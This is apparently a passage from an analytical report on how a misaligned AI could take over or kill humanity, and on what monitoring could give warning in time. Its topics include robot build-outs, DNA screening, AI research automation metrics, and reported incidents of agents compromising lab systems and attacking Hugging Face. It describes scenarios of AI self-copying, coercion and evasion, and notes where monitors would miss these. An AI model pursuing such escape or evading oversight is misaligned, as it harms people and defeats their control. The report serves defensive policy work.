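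Later in the scenario, the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, quotes this passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone is killed. He thinks their writers treat the physical world like a chessboard, where the cleverer player always finds a way to win.

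The strength of this objection depends on what the AI has to move. If a robot weighs 60 kilograms, 12 million of them weigh 720,000 tonnes. That is less than 0.01% of the roughly 12 billion tonnes of cargo that the world's ships carry each year, and less than 1% of the weight of the vehicles that car factories produce each year. Binder points out that robots and cars use similar parts, including motors, batteries and sensors, so a government could convert some car factories, although the robots' hands and precise joints would still need new suppliers.

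Ordinary solar panels weigh about 11 kilograms per square metre, so a million square kilometres of them would weigh 11 billion tonnes, nearly as much as all the cargo that ships carry in a year. Moving that much in three months looks impossible with a fleet like today's. Thin panels made near where the AI installed them would avoid much of the problem. The AI could also manage with far fewer panels, because it needs only enough power to survive. Kaveh's objection is therefore convincing against the scenario's final months, but much less convincing against its claim of a million robots a month.

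The programmer George Hotz, whose company comma makes a driver-assistance device, described other physical delays in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He was criticising a later scenario, AI 2040, but the same delays would apply to AI 2027. A ship from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make in a factory where human workers add little to that time. Work is also delayed when a supplier sends the wrong part, a component fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to a circuit board.

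A fixed delay matters much more to a fast-growing economy than to a slow one. If new equipment starts work τ days after the existing equipment begins making it, then the growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀e^(−gτ),

where g₀ is the rate without the delay. Hotz's three months and three weeks come to about 112 days.

| Doubling time without the delay | Doubling time with a 112-day delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 months |
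| 30 days | 80 days |
| 7 days | 43 days |

Hotz's delays would barely affect the yearly doubling that Binder and Forethought expect at first, but they would prevent an economy from doubling every week. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it applies the delay to all equipment, and steel and concrete take less than three months to make. An AI could also redesign the chipmaking process. A chip takes three months largely because it goes through hundreds of successive steps and waits in queues between them, and a factory with spare machines could shorten the queues.

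Faults are harder to put into a formula. Each one adds a round of diagnosis and repair, and a new factory usually has many at once. Tesla promised 10,000 humanoid robots for 2025 and did not deliver them on time, although AgiBot and Unitree have expanded quickly in the same industry. Hotz himself calls these problems manageable. A capable AI might prevent some faults by checking designs more carefully, but it would learn about a bad batch of motors only when they started to fail.

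Secrecy would make all of this harder. In AI 2027, people welcome the factories, so the AI can use human ships, mines and suppliers. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* describes an AI that takes over one country and builds there for about a year before attacking the others. Its robot economy would eventually have to be about as large as the world's, and other countries might bomb it if they discovered it early. Hiding the factories underground would protect them but cut them off from sunlight.

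### One robot for each worker?

Estimates that count humanoid robots can overstate the task of replacing human workers. K. Eric Drexler thinks automated production need not replace workers with robots one for one. At ports, for example, shippers began packing goods into standard containers, and a few cranes did the work that had required large gangs of dockworkers.

Binder's breakdown of the jobs in heavy industry supports this view. He found that more than half of the tasks would be unnecessary in an automated economy or could be done remotely. Another 6% involved operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% involved inspecting things or reading instruments. Only about a third required movement and skilled hands, and half of that manual work was in factories, where engineers can rearrange a job to suit a machine. Specialised machines are also available in much larger numbers than humanoids.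 Candelon and Asséo report that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, which implies about 600,000 worldwide.

Lee agrees that specialised machines will do most of the work, but he thinks companies will still need people. He expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot or repairing it. Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks would be beyond today's robot hardware even with human-level AI in control, especially threading loose cables and working by touch inside cramped machinery. An economy that couldn't automate those tasks could still grow very fast, because people would move into the remaining jobs. But it would depend on those people, and an AI that killed the last repair workers would be unable to keep its machines running.

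## What should be monitored, and where would warning come too late?

Replacing millions of workers with robots would take years and would be hard to hide, while an AI could copy itself to another computer in an afternoon. The useful measure here is warning time, the time between the first sign outsiders can see and the point after which they can no longer prevent the outcome. If W is the warning time, N is the delay before anyone recognises the sign, and R is the further delay before people have done something effective about it, monitoring helps only if

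W > N + R.

Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. In the first, a misaligned AI needs a network of robot factories, and outsiders can see the first building sites three years before the factories can run without people. Inspectors take four months to work out what the sites are for, and governments take another eight months to stop the work, which leaves two years to spare.

In the second case, an AI starts copying itself onto other companies' computers. A hosting company could see odd traffic two weeks before the copies spread too widely for anyone to remove. The company takes a week to recognise the problem, and governments take another 12 weeks to agree on a shutdown, so their agreement comes 11 weeks too late. Recognising the problem instantly would save only one week. Monitoring would help only if people could see an earlier sign or act much faster.

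False alarms make the delays longer. Suppose 1% of unusual building projects serve a hostile AI, and an indicator flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it flags nine hostile and 99 harmless ones, so about 92% of the alarms are false. A government would reasonably want more evidence before closing a factory, and collecting it uses up warning time.

### The first sign on each pathway

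| Pathway | Earliest sign outsiders could see | Who could see it | How it might mislead | Likely warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Incident reports, or figures on how much AI research AI does | AI companies and hosting firms, then regulators | Bugs and human hackers look similar, and research figures can rise without faster progress | Hours to months |
| Existing-equipment | Contracts and policies that give AI control of weapons or power grids | Legislators, auditors, journalists | Crews may follow an AI's advice while keeping formal control | Years for the handover, minutes for an attack |
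| Human-mediated | People reporting strange requests or payments | Employers, banks, police | Most reports will concern ordinary fraud, and people who agree rarely report it | Days to years |
| Known-science | A suspicious order for biological material | Suppliers, then police | Legitimate researchers order similar things | Weeks to months |
| Build-out | Building permits, power connections, robot shipments | Planners, utilities, satellite firms | It looks like an ordinary boom | Years |
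| New-science | Papers, patents and purchases of specialised equipment | Scientists in the field, equipment makers | A company may stop publishing for commercial reasons | Unknown |

The warning times are rough judgements, like the latencies given earlier for the same pathways.

If an AI could turn existing weapons on people only after armed forces had put it in charge of them, there would be years of warning before the handover was complete and very little afterwards. The handover would produce years of budgets, contracts and policy documents. A US law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress every year until 2029 which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Much of the detail will be secret, and a count of autonomous weapons leaves out those whose crews fire at whatever a computer recommends. Legislators could also ask how often officers reject an AI's recommendations,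 and how many companies' models the armed forces depend on. A low rejection rate could mean either that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Governments have done more to monitor synthetic DNA than most other materials on these pathways. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and some print it themselves on benchtop machines. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding choke point, a stage that many different projects have to pass through.

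On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, from suppliers on a public list. Those suppliers must check who their customers are, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening services that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

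NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives more detail on enforcement in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It welcomes a rule requiring benchtop machines to refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

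Screening does well on the warning-time test because a supplier can hold a suspicious order while it investigates. R is close to zero for that order, and the supplier doesn't have to wait for governments to agree before acting.

The largest gap is that the rules bind only people who take federal money. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy also depends on NIST's budget, and a future president could revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who says the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines, although many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy old machines back.

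Congress could close the gap for private customers. Two bipartisan bills are pending, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law that covers every supplier. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, which GEN covered in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Other countries need rules too, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. It also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

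Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised the danger, suppliers would catch 72% of dangerous orders placed at random. If a project needed three such orders and they were independent, the chance of catching at least one would be about 98%. Real orders are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

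Screening appears to be good value. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar result in the United States. Two of the three work for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Any such estimate also depends on a guess about how likely an attack is.

A flagged order is useful only if someone can follow up on it. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) points out that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the US biosecurity system cannot detect or respond to some classes of threat.

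### Chips, data centres and robots

Every pathway needs chips to run the AI, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A large data centre also needs permits, a power connection and a building that satellites can photograph. Records of chips and data centres can show where a very capable AI might be running and how quickly the world's computing capacity is growing.

They reveal much less about what the chips are doing. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so a perfect register of the world's chips would show almost no change while AI improved thirtyfold.

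OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a real example of the same problem. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Anyone monitoring only total computing power would have seen little sign of one of the company's more important safety decisions that year.

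Robots are easier to interpret, because an AI that wants to replace human workers needs machines to do their jobs. Timothy B. Lee treats humanoid robots as the "canary in the coal mine" (Cotra and Lee). He expects specialised machines to keep needing people beside them, so if robotics advanced rapidly but produced few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation as a warning sign. She also wants a graph of how robot hands are improving, and wonders whether engineers could build an excellent hand with $100 million.

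Robot makers publicise their shipments, but the counts for early 2026 differ by about a factor of two. Output was doubling every five months then, so the timing of any warning based on those counts is uncertain by about five months. This uncertainty would matter more if governments agreed to limit production. In *AI 2040*, a plan recommended by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To enforce a limit on robot production, inspectors would need much better counts than the industry now publishes.

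### How many people does AI still need?

Cotra mainly proposes mapping the whole AI supply chain and tracking how many people it needs. Researchers would record what people and machines do at each stage, including in chip factories, power stations and mines. They would then estimate how many of those people could die without affecting the AI systems, and repeat this as automation spread. Her guess of tens of millions today is only a starting point.

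The number of workers an AI would need matters because it might secretly recruit or coerce a few thousand, but not millions. The warning time depends on how fast that number falls. Suppose governments decide to act when it reaches 300,000, because they think 3,000 would be too late. If the number halves every year, they have about six and a half years before it reaches 3,000. If it falls tenfold every year, they have two, which would still be enough if the response took one.

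The count of people AI needs could mislead. Payrolls overstate it, because companies often keep workers whom machines could replace. The total also doesn't show how hard workers are to replace, and a thousand irreplaceable technicians protect people better than a million workers whom robots could replace next month. The count might fall suddenly if a single new robot learned the last difficult jobs. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing the count for each industry, along with the tasks that nobody has yet automated.

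More importantly, the count measures whether an AI could survive human extinction. An AI that millions of people willingly worked for could take control without the count falling.

### Would control be lost before the economy showed it?

Physical choke points are worth monitoring because every slow scenario has to pass through them. An AI can change its plans, but it still needs motors to build robots and manufactured chips to run on. Purchases of physical goods also leave invoices, which are hard to erase once somebody has seen them.

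An argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, weakens this case. He criticised forecasters who planned to use world economic growth to judge how close transformative AI was. In his view, the point of no return is what matters, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. More capable AI would cause both economic growth and the point of no return, but each might require different abilities and follow after a different delay, and nobody has shown that the delays are similar.

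Kokotajlo gives several reasons why humans might lose control to AI before economic growth accelerates. An AI may acquire the skills to win a political struggle or a war more easily than the skills to speed up a whole economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Faster growth also requires new products and factories, whereas an AI trying to keep its freedom may only need to persuade powerful people to continue ignoring its critics.

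His historical example is European colonialism. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and by 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, as well as the Philippines and the East Indies. World economic growth took off only later, with the Industrial Revolution. On this reading, people in much of the world had lost control of their future long before economic statistics would have given them reason to worry.

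A commenter objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly twice the world rate, so an observer who looked at the right countries might have noticed something. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries' output is a better measure than the world's. He thought the share prices of AI companies would also be significantly better than world output, though still not great. He claimed only that control might be lost first.

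AI 2027 describes a scenario in which robot production, a physical indicator, rises too late to serve as a warning. Factories reach a million robots a month about a year after people have probably lost their last chance of keeping control. If a government waited for that figure before acting, it would by then be taking advice from the AI it needed to stop.

Physical choke points are good places to watch for a pandemic or for an AI becoming able to outlive humanity, because those outcomes require material things, but they are less useful for detecting loss of control through persuasion, hacking or delegation, which may require no new materials or equipment. Kokotajlo's argument is persuasive about loss of control, but it is about economic growth as a warning sign and does not imply that no other sign would come in time. In one of his scenarios, AI passes the point of no return while growth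 is still normal, yet smaller failures have already alarmed people. That is a reason to monitor changes inside the companies that build AI.

### Measuring inside AI companies

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. The participants disagreed about how far the automation of AI research would go, but broadly agreed that an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started to operate outside. They also noted a more hopeful possibility, close to Tom Reed's argument, that skill at AI research might not quickly carry over to other work. That delay would give governments time to respond, but they could use it only if they knew about the acceleration.

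AI companies now publish some figures on how much work their agents do. By mid-August 2026, AI agents worked 3.1 workdays for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation (OpenAI). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked that month. These ratios can't show which company is more automated, because OpenAI counted only its research organisation and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's.

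Other figures are meant to show who directs the work. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of AI research tasks to make such figures comparable, and OpenAI has already used it to sort its own data.

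Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and recommend reading them together, because each can mislead. Some examples show why:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI could do the work | Real research is messier, and test answers can leak into training data |
| Share of research spending that goes to computing | Whether machines are replacing staff | The share also rises if chips become dearer |
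| Number of human researchers | Whether people are leaving the process | A company may cut or add staff for other reasons |
| AI's role in major decisions | How much authority people have given up | Staff may disagree about what counts as a major decision |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Whether AI software is improving faster | Results depend on which test the company chooses |

Test scores can give earlier warning than hiring or spending, because an AI usually acquires an ability before companies use it. Toner and colleagues warn that if automation moved quickly, AI might displace human researchers before employment figures showed it. They rank research tasks by level, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to setting strategy, and suggest measuring how quickly AI advances through each level. In early 2026 they knew of no tests for the top two levels,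 but tests of research taste have since begun to cover generating ideas.

The compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring an intelligence explosion directly, but companies would have to publish it often. In the earlier example with r at 3, AI software improves 32-fold in 74 days. A company that reported every quarter could publish a normal figure, and the explosion could be over before its next report was due.

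Outsiders also have to trust the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk teams. In an early example of such access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw a great deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. As a partial solution, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments and that the public see only industry-wide totals.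 OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

Even with good data, people would still have to agree on when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that proposals to measure automation don't specify which value would mean excessive risk. Google DeepMind does have thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research, and it reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had reached neither. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 31% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027. At the workshop, people who expected an explosion and people who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. If they wait for the data before agreeing on a threshold, they will lose warning time arguing about it.

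Incident reports can reveal dangers that averages hide, such as an agent attacking another company's computers, but they help only if they arrive in time. California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. In the invented software case, warning comes two weeks ahead, so a report on the fifteenth day would be too late even if the state responded instantly. Companies that look harder find more incidents, so more reports would not necessarily mean more danger.

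The main advantage of monitoring inside a company is that the people who see the problem can also stop it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. No court, regulator or foreign government had to agree. R can therefore be very short when managers want to act, but this doesn't show that they would stop for three months while a rival carried on. The agents had also attacked Hugging Face before the shutdown.

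### Defences that have to exist beforehand

If warning time is shorter than the fastest realistic response, the response has to be ready before the warning comes. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) applies this argument to biological weapons. Scientists have recently used AI to help produce new viruses. Guerra wants several layers of defence in place before anyone proves that AI can help make an effective weapon, because waiting for proof would mean waiting for an attack.

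If infections double every five days in a pandemic, discovering the outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gains about 33 days. That is enough time to hand out protective masks that are already stockpiled, but not to produce a new vaccine. Britain began vaccinating the public against COVID-19 in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Gronvall calls DNA screening only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation (王). Those defences work whether the disease comes from an AI, a terrorist or an animal, so nobody has to identify the source before using them.

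The same reasoning applies to an attack through existing networks. A utility can't get a large transformer within days of an attack, but it can keep spares, manual controls and people who know how to use them. Backups that no network can reach would also shorten repairs. In the earlier formula for a repeated attack, cutting the average repair from 30 days to two reduced the share of systems out of action from 75% to 17%, with no improvement in detection.

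Preparing for a software intelligence explosion mostly means making decisions in advance. A company and its government could agree on which measurements would trigger a pause, who could order it and what evidence would end it. This would remove months of argument from R, although managers could still ignore the agreement. The agreement would also cause some unnecessary pauses, so it might first require only a short, minimally disruptive pause while investigators checked the alarm.

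These defences cost money even in years when nothing happens, which makes them easy to cut. They are also weakest against a gradual handover, in which governments and companies choose to rely on an AI and see no attack to defend against. Stockpiles don't help in that case, so legislators would have to decide which powers people must keep, such as command of weapons and the ability to replace an AI supplier, while they could still enforce the decision without the AI's help.
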